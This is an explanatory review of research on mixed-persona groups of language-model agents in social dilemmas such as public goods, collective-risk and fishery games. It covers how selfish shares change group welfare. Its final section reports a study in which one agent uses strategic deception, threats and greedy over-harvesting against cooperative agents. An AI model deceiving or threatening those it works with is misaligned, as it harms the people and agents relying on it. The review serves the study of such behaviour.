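# Mixed-persona groups of language-model agents and how well they cooperate

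## What is a mixed-persona population, and what counts as cooperation in it?

A mixed-persona population is a group of language-model agents that play a game together while following different personality instructions. A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads the state of a game as text and either replies with an action or writes a strategy that acts for it. Its personality instruction, called a persona, may be one adjective or a paragraph, and gives the agent a character, a role or a set of values. The group's composition is the share of each persona in it, which experimenters vary to see how the group fares.

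The games are social dilemmas, in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does so. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, give the example of many AI assistants, each working for a different user, that share an online service with limited capacity. An assistant that sends requests aggressively does better for its own user, but if too many do this, the service slows down for everyone. Users cannot approve every request, so they give a general direction and leave the rest to the software. A persona is a simple stand-in for that direction. Other researchers use personas to imitate human groups, which raises separate doubts about how well the imitation works.

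### From prompt to action

Researchers can give a model a persona simply by describing it in the prompt. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) did this with three 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. One of their altruistic prompts begins "You are a selfless philanthropist dedicated to improving the lives of others", and one of their selfish prompts begins "You are a shrewd businessperson who excels at identifying opportunities for personal profit". Neither prompt mentions the payoffs of any game, so the model has to infer how a philanthropist, for example, would choose between "Project One" and "Project Two".

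The conversation opens with the persona, followed by a description of the game, the partner and the payoffs. A script then prompts the model for its choice, reports what the partner chose and what each side earned, and repeats this for six rounds. Every agent is also told to earn as much money as possible, which is an odd instruction for an altruistic persona like the philanthropist. Phelps and Russell kept it the same for all personas so that any difference in play would come from the persona.

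Agents prompted to be altruistic cooperated in 67% of rounds on average, cooperative ones in 62%, agents with a neutral prompt or none in 56%, selfish ones in 41% and competitive ones in 34%. Early role-prompt studies like this one established that a single agent broadly follows such an instruction. If it didn't, there would be little point in building a mixed group. The results also give a reason not to take the labels literally, since the "selfish" agents still cooperated in about two of every five rounds.

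Group simulations often have more steps in each round. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) have agents fish a shared lake. Each month, every agent privately decides how much to catch, the remaining fish reproduce, and the agents discuss the result. The prompt for each decision contains the task, the latest harvest information, the agent's most relevant memories and its persona, if it has one.

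Willis and colleagues instead asked a model once to design a strategy, such as an altruistic or a selfish one, and then had the same model turn its description into a short computer program that plays all 20 rounds. After each round, the program receives the number of other players who cooperated, but not their identities. This takes little enough computation to run groups of 256, and a developer can read the program before anyone uses it. However, the agent cannot rethink its strategy during the game, and can react to the others only if its program provides for it. One altruistic program by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperates in the first round and continues as long as at least half of the others cooperated in the round before. Below that, it cooperates with a probability that falls to 25% when almost nobody else cooperates. So even an altruistic persona can produce a conditional cooperator,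 which cooperates as long as enough others do, rather than a committed cooperator, which cooperates whatever the others do.

The exact wording matters too. Willis and colleagues used four words for a prosocial attitude (altruistic, benevolent, collective and prosocial) and four for a selfish one (individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested and selfish). Most of the words produced the expected strategies. But in the game about harvesting a shared resource, strategies written under the word "collective" resembled the selfish strategies more than the other three prosocial sets, with all three models tested.

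### What the mixture consists of

"Mixed" can refer to personas, to models or to the kind of player, and the evidence differs accordingly.

The cleanest design takes one model and gives its copies different personas. Willis and colleagues, for instance, fill some seats in a group with a model's collective strategies and the rest with the same model's selfish ones, then vary the proportion. Since the model is constant, a change in the outcome comes from the personas. (Broadly, welfare falls as the selfish share grows.)

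Groups that combine different models lose this advantage, because the same persona can produce different behaviour in each model. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy against all possible histories of a short four-player public goods game. The collective strategies from Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 68% of the time, while those from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cooperated only 39% of the time. A group that is half "collective" can therefore behave differently when the model changes, and if both model and persona vary, separating their effects requires care.

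Some experiments pair language-model agents with scripted players, simple programs whose behaviour the experimenter fixes in advance. Phelps and Russell's study used only scripted partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move after opening with cooperation in one case and defection in the other. Researchers can use scripted players to measure how a model responds to a known opponent, but not to learn whether a persona-driven agent in their place would have kept to its role, because a script cannot depart from its role.

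In Faulkner and colleagues' simulated lake, only the agents who lead or stand for election have distinct social values. The voters are neutral, so a "balanced" population there means a balanced set of candidates.

### The four games

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. With Phelps and Russell's payoffs, two cooperators earn $5 each and two defectors earn $3 each. If only one player defects, the defector earns $7 and the cooperator earns nothing. Whatever the partner does, defection pays more in any single round, yet two defectors each earn $2 less than two cooperators. Repetition matters because a partner can respond to a defection in the next round.

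The public goods game extends this conflict to a larger group. Each of n players either pays one unit into a pool or keeps it. The experimenter multiplies the pool by k and shares it equally among all players, whoever paid. If n_c players cooperate by paying in, each of them earns n_c × k / n. A defector earns the same share plus the unit it kept. With four players and a multiplier of 2, a round can end in five ways:

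| Cooperators | Each cooperator earns | Each defector earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0 | – | 1 | 4 |

When all four cooperate, each earns 2. If one defects, it earns 2.5 and the others earn 1.5. The defector is a free-rider, a player who takes the shared benefit without contributing. In every row of the table, a contributor gives up one unit and gets back only half a unit, so defecting earns a player 0.5 more but lowers the group's total by 1. If all four defect for this reason, each earns 1.

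In a collective-risk dilemma, contributions help only if there are enough of them. Willis and colleagues give every player a benefit of 2 if at least half the group cooperates, and each defector again keeps its own unit. With four players, the threshold is two. If exactly two cooperate, they earn 2 each and the defectors earn 3 each, for a total of 10. If all four cooperate, the total is only 8, because two of the contributions were unnecessary. The total is lowest when only one player cooperates, because that player gives up its unit and no one receives the benefit. The group then earns 3, one less than if nobody had cooperated.

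In a common-pool resource game, players harvest a stock that regrows, such as fish or timber, and cooperation means restraint. In Willis and colleagues' version, a cooperator takes half of its equal share of the stock and a defector takes the whole share. For example, four players might start with a full stock of 16 units. If all four cooperate, each takes 2, and the remaining 8 units grow back to 16. If one defects and takes 4 instead, the remaining 6 units grow back to only 13.5, so everyone has less to harvest next time. If all four defect, nothing is left to regrow and the game is effectively over after one round. This delayed damage distinguishes the game from the public goods game, where each round starts afresh.

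### Measuring how the group did

Counting cooperative moves is the obvious measure, but it does not always track what the group gets out of them. Willis and colleagues use welfare efficiency instead. They add up the rewards of all players over all rounds and rescale the sum so that 0 is the worst total possible in that game and 1 the best:

welfare efficiency = (total − worst total) / (best total − worst total)

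For the public goods round with one defector, this gives (7 − 4) / (8 − 4), or 0.75. The score in this game always equals the share of players who cooperated, but in the collective-risk dilemma, universal cooperation among four players scores about 0.71 because more players contributed than necessary. Universal defection scores about 0.14 because nobody wasted a contribution. With 64 players and a threshold of 32, universal defection scores 0.24. The same score can therefore correspond to a little cooperation in one game and none in another.

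For shared resources, researchers also report survival time, which is the number of rounds before the resource or the group living on it collapses. A group that lasts to the end scores the full length of the simulation, which is six months in Faulkner and colleagues' fishery. The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and what remains after each harvest is multiplied by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to that limit. At the average factor of 2, eight agents can each take 6.25 tons from a full lake, and the 50 tons left will double to 100.

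Survival time should be considered together with total reward, because a group can preserve a resource and still gain little from it. In one set of runs, Faulkner and colleagues let agents of OpenAI's model GPT-4.1 conceal their reasoning and gave the group a permanent leader. Under a competitive leader, the agents emptied the lake in the first month, with a total catch of 100 tons. Under an altruistic leader, the lake survived all six months in every run, but the average total catch was just 102.9 tons. The second group lasted six times as long but caught little more because it left most of the fish it could safely have caught.

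### Selfish is not the same as competitive

Words like "selfish" are imprecise, and several studies replace them with social value orientation (SVO), a measure from psychology. SVO is an angle that shows how much weight a player gives to others' rewards relative to its own. At 0 degrees the player values only its own reward, at 45 degrees it values both equally, and at 90 degrees it values only others' rewards. A negative angle means the player prefers others to get less.

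Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, find the angle by asking a person to divide money between themselves and someone else in six different choices. They average the amounts for each side, subtract 50 from both averages, and compute

SVO = arctan [(average for the other − 50) / (average for oneself − 50)]

They then sort the angles into bands:

| Orientation | Angle | What the player wants |
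|---|---|---|
| Altruist | above 57.15° | the other's gain, even at its own expense |
| Prosocial | 22.45° to 57.15° | a good joint result, or an equal one |
| Individualist | −12.04° to 22.45° | its own gain, with indifference to the other's |
| Competitive | below −12.04° | to come out ahead of the other |

The limits are based on the scores of people who choose consistently. For example, a perfectly consistent competitor scores −16.26 degrees on these six choices and the lowest-scoring consistent individualist scores −7.82, so the boundary between the two groups is set halfway between those scores. Faulkner and colleagues copy the bands into their persona prompts, along with a definition of each orientation and a specific angle, such as 25.10 degrees for a prosocial leader.

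Most people use "selfish" to mean individualist, which is different from competitor. In one of the six choices, the options range from 100 for the chooser and 50 for the other person to 85 for the chooser and 15 for the other person. An individualist takes the 100, while a consistent competitor takes the 85, giving up 15 to make the other person lose 35. Both defect in a single round of the public goods game, so their behavior there is indistinguishable, but it may differ over many rounds. An individualist has a reason to spare a fishery that it wants to harvest again next month, while a competitor may accept a depleted fishery if the others suffer more.

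All four words that Willis and colleagues use for selfish agents describe self-interest, and none refers to harming others. Phelps and Russell's competitive prompts include a ruthless trader who enjoys outsmarting others, so findings about one kind of agent may not hold for the other.

Simulated groups also don't usually have the same proportions of each type as human groups. Murphy and colleagues tested 56 students and found that, averaged over several measures, about 59% were prosocial, 35% individualist and 3% competitive. In Faulkner and colleagues' elections, a balanced slate has one candidate from each of the four bands, so a quarter of the candidates are competitive.

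### What people do in such games

Experiments with people provide a baseline for interpreting the simulations. Many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute when others do rather than always or never. In repeated public goods games, contributions tend to fall over the rounds because people who gave at first see others giving less and cut back.

Most experiments last an hour or two, so it is harder to establish whether the decline continues indefinitely. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had the same 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over 20 weekdays, with randomly assigned, anonymous partners. Players defected earlier and earlier in the game for about a week, and then the decline stopped. About 40% of the players kept cooperating as long as their partner did, although they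 earned less than those who defected first. The others had learned that they were reasonably likely to meet such a partner, and that they earned more by cooperating until the last few rounds.

Mao and colleagues then simulated the same game with different numbers of these resilient cooperators. Without any, cooperation unravelled back to the first round. When their share was above about 10%, cooperation survived among the self-interested players as well. The result is encouraging, but the setting was favourable because first-round cooperation was above 80% from the first day and players could guess that they would meet again. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reviewed earlier experiments on this game in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and still judged the evidence inconclusive on whether cooperation falls with experience.

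I would be wrong to carry the 10% over to larger groups.

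## How does group welfare change as the share of selfish agents grows?

Mao and colleagues' figure of about 10% comes from a two-player game, in which a cooperator needs only one willing partner at a time. In a group of 64, one agent's contribution is a small part of what everyone receives, and the agent cannot withhold it from free-riders without also withholding it from cooperators. The effect of a growing selfish share on such a group depends on the game's payoffs and on how the agents respond to each other. Working out the effect of the payoffs first is useful because whatever they can't explain must come from the responses.

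### Agents that never react

The table gives the welfare efficiency of a group of four agents in the three games of Willis and colleagues, assuming each agent either always cooperates or always defects. The values are calculated from the payoff equations, not simulated. The last column covers all 20 rounds because each harvest changes the stock for the next one.

| Cooperators | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
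|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.14 | 0 |

In the public goods game, efficiency equals the share of cooperators, which gives a straight line. The line stays straight even if the agents are less rigid than this. If prosocial agents cooperate in a fraction a of rounds and selfish ones in a fraction b, and neither kind takes any notice of the others, a group with a share x of prosocial agents has an expected efficiency of

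x × a + (1 − x) × b

This makes the public goods game the best of the three for detecting whether agents respond to each other, because nothing else can bend the curve.

In the collective-risk dilemma, group welfare drops sharply at a threshold even if agents don't react to one another, because the group loses the entire benefit when fewer than half its members contribute. In a group of 64, 32 cooperators produce a total of 160 units per round, the best possible result, while 31 produce 33, the worst. Most groups are not so close to the threshold.

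In the common-pool game, the damage from selfish agents builds up over the rounds. If c is the share of agents who show restraint, each harvest leaves c/2 of the stock. A low stock can then roughly triple before the next harvest, so each round multiplies it by about 3c/2, and it grows only if c is above two thirds. In that case the stock settles at (3c − 2) / c² of its capacity, which is 4/9 when three of four agents show restraint. When only two of four do, less than 5% of the stock is left by the tenth round.

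The lone defector in a group of four still gains from this. If the full stock is 16 units, it collects about 46 units over 20 rounds, compared with 40 if it had held back like the others. Each of the other three collects 23 instead of 40.

### Writing and mixing the strategies

Willis and colleagues had three language models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, write strategies for these games. They gave each model the rules and payoffs and told it that its opponents were anonymous strategies from other AI systems with no shared norms. They then asked for an adaptive strategy that fit one of the eight attitude words, including what to do in the first and last rounds. The strategies written for the four prosocial words form the Collective set, and those written for the four selfish words form the Selfish set.

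After a model turned its description into code, Willis and colleagues ran the program on a few sample histories. If it crashed, they asked for new code from the same description. They kept programs that ran but had poor strategic logic, because a real user could end up with the same ones. They generated 128 strategies for each word, which gave 512 Collective and 512 Selfish strategies per model and game, or 9,216 in total.

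Willis and colleagues then varied the mixture from all Selfish to all Collective in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. For each composition, they drew strategies at random from one model, had the group play 20 rounds, and repeated this 200 times. The repetition is important because strategies written under the same attitude can differ a lot, so a single draw of four could easily be unrepresentative.

The earlier cooperation rates of 68% for Claude's Collective strategies and 39% for Gemini's come from a test on every possible history of a seven-round game. The full results cover both sets and all three games:

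| Model | Set | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Collective | 68% | 79% | 51% |
| Claude | Selfish | 8% | 19% | 28% |
| Gemini | Collective | 39% | 70% | 33% |
| Gemini | Selfish | 14% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT | Collective | 67% | 91% | 67% |
| GPT | Selfish | 9% | 24% | 15% |

The Collective strategies cooperate more than the Selfish ones in every case, so the prompts work. But these rates are a poor guide to how a group will behave, because three quarters of each average comes from choices in the last round. The number of possible histories quadruples with each round, so 4,096 of the 5,461 histories in the test lead up to the last one. Selfish strategies almost always defect in that round, when their choice can no longer affect later play. Many of Gemini's Collective strategies also defect then in the public goods and common-pool games, so their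 averages probably understate how much they cooperate for most of the game.

### A sudden collapse in the public goods game

Groups using Claude's or GPT's strategies keep cooperating while the share of Collective strategies is large, but their welfare collapses when that share falls to around 40%. When Selfish strategies dominate, GPT's groups score close to the lowest possible, with nearly every agent defecting in every round. Welfare would fall in a straight line as the Selfish share grew if the agents ignored each other's behavior, so they must be responding to each other.

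For each set of programs, Willis and colleagues publish the strategy closest to the average. GPT's typical Collective program cooperates in the first round, and after that only if at least half the group, itself included, cooperated in the previous round. The typical Selfish program defects at first, but starts to cooperate when at least half of its opponents have cooperated for two rounds and the number cooperating isn't falling. It stops cooperating permanently after two bad rounds in a row, and always defects in the last round.

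Tracing these two programs by hand shows that switching a single agent from Collective to Selfish can end cooperation. In a group of 64 with 32 copies of each, the Collective agents keep each other cooperating for the first two rounds. The Selfish agents then join them, and all 64 cooperate until the final round, when the Selfish agents defect. The group's efficiency is 0.925, compared with 0.5 for agents that don't react to each other. With 31 Collective and 33 Selfish agents, the first round has one cooperator too few for the Collective agents to continue. They stop, nobody cooperates again, and the efficiency is 0.024.

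Actual mixtures should change less abruptly than this, because the strategies in each set differ. The collapse near 40% also suggests that many Collective programs cooperate even when fewer than half of their opponents do. On average, Claude's and GPT's Collective strategies are fairly close to cooperating whenever at least one of three opponents cooperated last time. Willis and colleagues consider this only weak support for the explanation, but I find it convincing together with the code, since a rule that depends on what others did will amplify whichever behaviour is already common.

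Gemini's groups are the exception, maintaining good welfare even when every strategy in the group is Selfish, although Gemini's Collective strategies had the lowest cooperation rate in the exhaustive test. Its Selfish strategies cooperate far more than those of the other two models in every round except the last. The difference in the opening round seems to matter most, because if enough agents start by cooperating, the others have something to reciprocate. A typical Selfish program from Gemini also keeps cooperating as long as its last payoff was at least one unit, which is what it would have had by keeping its money in a group of defectors. So a developer who judged the models only by how much their prosocial agents cooperate would have chosen the wrong one for a mostly selfish group.

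Agents can react this way only if they see what others do. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) varied how much information agents received about their peers, and welfare in the public goods game was highest when they received none. More information linked the agents' choices more closely and spread free-riding. The paper does not describe the groups in that comparison as mixtures of personas, but the result fits the collapse, because seeing what others do helps only if enough of them cooperate.

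### Too much cooperation in the collective-risk dilemma

When a group needs only half its members to contribute, all three models' groups do best with roughly equal numbers of Collective and Selfish strategies. Claude's groups need about 40% Collective strategies to reach high welfare, GPT's about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. In a group that succeeds with 40%, some of the Selfish members must also be contributing. Groups made up mainly of Collective strategies contribute more than they need to and lose some of the reward they could have kept.

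Groups with a selfish majority do worse as they get larger. In groups of 64 made up largely of Selfish strategies, contributions never reach the threshold with any of the models. Simple probability accounts for part of this, because small groups are more likely to succeed by luck. If each agent contributed independently with a probability of 40%, at least half would contribute in 52% of groups of four, 28% of groups of 16 and only 7% of groups of 64. When the average agent is more likely than not to contribute, larger groups have the advantage, so in both cases the outcome is more predictable in a larger group.

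Over-cooperation can protect a group when a member stops contributing, a benefit the efficiency score doesn't measure. An experiment by Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* illustrates this, though with different models and no personas. Six players received 40 units each and had ten rounds to contribute 120 units together. If they fell short, each risked losing everything it had kept. Groups that aimed for exactly 120 often failed when one partner stopped contributing in the last round, while groups that habitually contributed more than needed could absorb the shortfall. A slightly wasteful group may therefore be a better choice when its composition is uncertain.

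Most models also contributed less as the number of seats held by Grok 4.20, the most generous model, rose from one to five. In groups with five Grok agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units on average, about half of its equal share of 20. In the public goods game, by contrast, cooperation encourages more cooperation. Similarly, Willis and colleagues find that many of their strategies for the collective-risk dilemma cooperate when others defect, but few of those for the public goods game do. If the group is already sure to reach its target, another contribution helps nobody, so even a prosocial agent can reasonably stop.

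### When the resource can run out

In the common-pool game, which model does best depends on group size. In groups of four, Gemini's strategies achieve good welfare at every composition, even when all four are Selfish. Four agents that always took their full share would exhaust the stock in one round, so these Selfish agents must be holding back. But in groups of 64, Gemini's strategies reach only 50% efficiency even when all of them are Collective.

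Claude's and GPT's strategies show the more intuitive pattern, in which all-Collective groups do well at every size and groups with a Selfish majority do worse as they grow. Claude's Selfish strategies harvest aggressively at first but become more restrained in later rounds, apparently because the stock is low by then. The programs for this game mostly respond to the remaining stock rather than to other agents' actions, so it is less clear that reciprocity explains a drop in welfare here.

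Willis and colleagues don't isolate the cause of Gemini's failure in large groups. The word "collective" may have contributed, since the strategies written under it resembled the Selfish ones in this game. These strategies make up a quarter of every Collective set, and a quarter of agents taking their full share would be enough to reduce the stock to 4/9 of capacity. However, the same was true of Claude and GPT, whose all-Collective groups did well, so the word can't be the whole explanation. A developer who tested Gemini's strategies only in groups of four would have missed the problem.

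Other common-pool experiments also give reason not to assume a single curve for all models. In the fishing societies of *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the share of altruistic agents had no consistent effect on survival time across models. In *Social Priors* (2026), by contrast, no group of five lasted the full 12 months with even one agent trained to be antisocial.

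### Why a large group asks more of its members

Group size also matters for another reason, which applies to agents that weigh their own reward against everyone else's. In the public goods game, Willis and colleagues keep the multiplier k at 2 for every group size. A contributor therefore gets back half of its unit in a group of four, but only 2/64, or about 3%, in a group of 64. In the larger group, the contributor's net loss is nearly twice as large, and the benefit to each of the other players is a sixteenth of what it was.

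Social value orientation shows what this means for a persona. Take an agent with an angle of θ that gives a weight of cos θ to its own reward and sin θ to the average reward of the others. Paying in costs the agent 1 − k/n and raises the others' average reward by k/n. It will therefore contribute regardless of what the others do only if

sin θ × (k/n) > cos θ × (1 − k/n)

which simplifies to

tan θ > (n − k) / k

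For four players and a multiplier of 2, the right-hand side is 1, so an agent needs an angle above 45 degrees to contribute, which means caring more about the others than about itself. For 64 players, the right-hand side is 31 and the angle must exceed 88 degrees. Almost no agents would contribute under this condition, since even one at the lower end of the altruist band, at 57.15 degrees, would stop contributing once the group had six members.

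The result depends heavily on what "the others' reward" means, however. Murphy and colleagues' test involves only one other person, so it doesn't settle how to extend the angle to a group. An agent could weigh the sum of the others' rewards instead of their average:

| Group size | Returned to the contributor per unit | Angle needed, weighing the average | Angle needed, weighing the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
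| 4 | 0.50 | 45.0° | 18.4° |
| 16 | 0.125 | 81.9° | 25.0° |
| 64 | 0.031 | 88.2° | 26.2° |
| 256 | 0.008 | 89.5° | 26.5° |

An agent that weighs the sum of the other players' payoffs needs only a moderately prosocial angle at any group size, because the many small benefits add up. Researchers who put an angle into a persona prompt should therefore state how the agent should count the other players. Otherwise, two agents with the same angle could reasonably make opposite decisions in a large group.

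It is also unclear how much this calculation affects the strategies of Willis and colleagues. They report no effect of group size on the public goods mixtures comparable to the one in the other two games, and the typical Collective programs from Claude and GPT base their decisions on the proportion of the group that cooperated, not on what a contribution returns. An agent that follows such a rule will be as cooperative in a group of 256 as in a group of four. The payoffs may matter more when people choose between strategies. Defecting earns a player 0.5 more per round than cooperating does in a group of four, and 0.97 more in a group of 64. Selfish strategies came to dominate the larger groups when simulated users copied higher earners.

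### Varying the values of a community

Few other studies vary the share of a persona in this way. The closest is *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the choice between cooperation and defection with a small simulated economy. Its residents are copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Every day each resident chooses one of three factories to work at, and the workers at each factory share its output equally. Residents also consume about one unit a day and die if they run out. They start with seven to nine units, enough for roughly a week.

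The residents can talk to each other, give resources away, and attack each other. An attacker is more likely to succeed if it is richer than its victim, and if it succeeds, it kills the victim and takes its resources. Residents can also propose to merge factories, or spend resources to create a new resident. Each resident remembers the last three days.

The three factories have a total capacity of 25 units a day, and a factory with six workers runs at half its capacity. If 15 residents split evenly among the factories, they would produce about 10.6 units a day and consume 15. The community therefore has to reorganise its production or lose members, even if nobody attacks anyone.

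Zhang and colleagues measure success by how many residents stay alive. They divide the population on each day by the initial population and average the result over all days:

nAUP = (1/T) × Σ (N_t / N_0)

Here, N_t is the population on day t, N_0 is the initial population and T is the number of days. The name stands for the normalised area under the population curve. A score of 1 means the community's average size equalled its initial size, and a growing community can score higher.

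The personas come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic values, which includes benevolence, power, security and tradition. For each value, one prompt tells the agent to hold it and another tells the agent to reject it. The prompt to reject benevolence is the closest equivalent to a Selfish prompt. It reads, "You act with indifference toward others' needs, focusing on your own advantage".

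Zhang and colleagues first gave the same prompt to all 25 residents. Communities that rejected benevolence or security quickly collapsed, while those that emphasised either value stabilised. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low. Conformity made almost no difference.

Emphasising tradition increased cooperation and made the distribution of resources more equal, but it also held back population growth, because residents preferred their established partners and were slow to accept newcomers. Agents that rejected power didn't build a thriving community either, because they insisted so strongly on equality that they had little incentive to expand. The number of survivors and the amount of cooperation are therefore different measures of success, and a persona can improve one at the expense of the other.

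### Do the studies agree on a threshold?

Zhang and colleagues then varied how common a value was, testing benevolence, tradition and power. They started with 15 residents and gave each one the value prompt with a probability of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The rest had no value prompt. For most values, they report disproportionately large shifts near 50%, which they describe as tipping points. They found similar trends with a Mistral model.

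The evidence for a threshold at 50% is weaker than it sounds. Each level had only three runs, and consecutive levels are almost four residents apart, so the sweep can't locate a break precisely. Zhang and colleagues' descriptions also vary. They place the break for rejecting benevolence near 25% in one passage, but put benevolence and tradition near 50% in another. In their example of an abrupt change, the score nearly doubles as the share of agents who emphasize benevolence rises from 75% to 100%, well above 50%. They also call the trends for benevolence and tradition relatively smooth. They do caution that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

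A separate analysis provides better evidence of tipping points, but in population size. Zhang and colleagues started communities with between 3 and 33 residents and estimated how a population of each size would change the next day. They found a stable population size and a lower threshold below which the population tended to shrink towards collapse. Without value prompts, the two were 19 residents apart. When half the residents rejected benevolence, the gap was only 5.4, so a few deaths could push a stable community below the threshold. When half rejected tradition, the gap widened slightly to 21.4. A gradual change in values could therefore leave a community looking healthy even though far fewer deaths could start a collapse.

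Both studies support the idea that welfare can change abruptly with composition, but they don't support a common threshold. In Willis and colleagues' public goods game, the collapse near 40% Collective occurs with two models and depends on how much cooperation their programs require from others. Gemini's strategies show no such collapse. In the collective-risk dilemma, the rules set the threshold at half, so a different rule would move it. The comparison groups also differ. Willis and colleagues replace selfish agents with explicitly prosocial ones, while Zhang and colleagues mix agents that reject benevolence with ordinary GPT-4o agents. Those ordinary agents were hardly neutral, since they scored 5.5 for benevolence on a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6.

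Selfish agents can also do harm below the threshold at which cooperation collapses. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a population of 104 agents play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs for five rounds, with five of the agents instructed to defect persistently. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the cooperation rate fell from 95.4% to 83.0%. If the other 99 agents had carried on as before, the five defectors would have lowered it only to about 90.8%. The rest of the drop must have come from the ordinary agents, whose cooperation rate fell to roughly 87%. A 5% share of defectors was nowhere near enough to make cooperation collapse, but the total drop was more than twice what their own defection accounted for.

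## How much can one agent unlike the rest change the outcome?

The five defectors in Chen and colleagues' population did much of their damage by changing how the ordinary agents played. The other agents' responses are easier to see in a small group with only one odd agent.

The harm a lone selfish agent can do to a shared resource depends first on how much the rules let it take. Willis and colleagues' common-pool game caps each agent's harvest at an equal share, so one defector among 63 restrained agents leaves the stock at about 98% of capacity. Other simulations have no such limit, so a single agent can empty the stock in one round.

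### A greedy newcomer in a fishing village

GovSim, an early simulation of language-model agents sharing a renewable resource, has no such limit. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents fished a lake with much the same monthly cycle as in Faulkner and colleagues' study. Each agent can ask for anything from 0 to 100 tons. The remaining fish always double, up to the lake's capacity of 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake is dead. Five agents can each take 10 tons a month from a full lake indefinitely. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable level.

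Piatti and colleagues tested how robust such agreements are by letting four agents fish together for three months and then adding a fifth. All five were copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The residents' persona described locals who care about their village and its people. The newcomer's described someone who wants to expand a fishing business, will break rules to do so, and doesn't care whether the lake has any fish in the future. The newcomer also had no record of the first three months, so it didn't know what the others had agreed. Even a considerate newcomer might have caught too much in its first month without that knowledge. Since the comparison groups had no newcomer, the test can't separate the effect of selfishness from that of ignorance.

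Piatti and colleagues repeated the test with shepherds on a shared pasture and with factory owners polluting a river. The resource regrows the same way in all three settings. Each setting had five runs of up to 12 months. In the table, an equality score of 100 means all agents earned the same.

| Setting | Runs lasting 12 months, without and with the newcomer | Average survival in months | Equality |
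|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 100% → 100% | 12 → 12 | 98 → 86 |
| Pasture | 20% → 0% | 6.6 → 4.4 | 95 → 87 |
| Pollution | 40% → 0% | 9.2 → 3.4 | 91 → 43 |

The fishery survived every time, although the catch was divided less equally. In one run, the newcomer took a large catch in its first month, then took less after discussions with the residents. In the pollution setting, the river usually failed almost as soon as the newcomer arrived.

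The resource follows the same arithmetic in all three settings, so that can't explain the difference. However, GPT-4o's groups often failed in the pasture and pollution settings even without a newcomer. Piatti and colleagues suggest that these settings are harder because agents must track two quantities, such as sheep and grass, instead of one. One greedy agent was therefore enough to make the already struggling groups collapse, but not the stable ones.

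The reported gains are less reliable. The average gain per agent falls from 66.0 to 34.8 units across the three settings, but this includes averages of about 12 units in the pasture and pollution settings, where every run collapsed. To reduce a stock from 100 to below 5, five agents must take at least 95 units, or 19 each, so these gains can't have been calculated on the same basis as the others. In the fishery, the baseline printed beside the newcomer's result is 108.8, which matches a different model, GPT-4-turbo. GPT-4o's groups averaged 71.4 without the newcomer and 81.0 with it. The newcomer may have caught fish that cautious residents were leaving in the lake.

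In principle, four residents can protect the lake from one greedy agent. Suppose the newcomer takes 20 tons a month and the residents continue to take 10 each. The stock falls from 100 tons to 80, then to 40, and the lake is empty in the third month. If the residents cut their catch to 7.5 tons each, the total catch stays at 50 tons and the lake survives. But they would give up a quarter of their income to someone who earns almost three times as much, so persuading the newcomer to take less is the better solution.

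### An agent that plans its defection

The newcomer had a short persona and could change its mind. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a much more determined opponent, in GovSim groups of four with one uncooperative agent. They used six kinds of behaviour:

- greedy exploitation, or taking more than a fair share
- strategic deception, or making cooperative promises while planning to break them
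- threats to make the others give up resources
- punishment of agents that break the rules, even at a cost to the punisher
- first-mover advantage, or acting early so that the others have to accept what is left
- panic buying, or taking too much for fear that others will do so first

For each behaviour, a separate model wrote several 12-month plans, discarded those that broke the rules, and chose the one with the best score for payoff, persuasiveness and similar criteria. It revised the plan after every month to fit what the other agents had done. Human annotators recognised the intended behaviour in 29 of 30 runs.

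The table compares fully cooperative groups with groups containing one uncooperative agent, averaged over the six behaviours:

| Model | Average survival in months, all cooperative | With one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1.0 |

Only the two OpenAI models' cooperative groups were perfectly stable, though Kulshreshtha and colleagues describe the cooperative groups in general that way. Mistral 7B's groups exhausted the resource in the first month even without an uncooperative agent, so adding one couldn't shorten their survival. One in five of GPT-5-mini's groups lasted the full 12 months with an uncooperative agent, so collapse wasn't inevitable for the stronger models.

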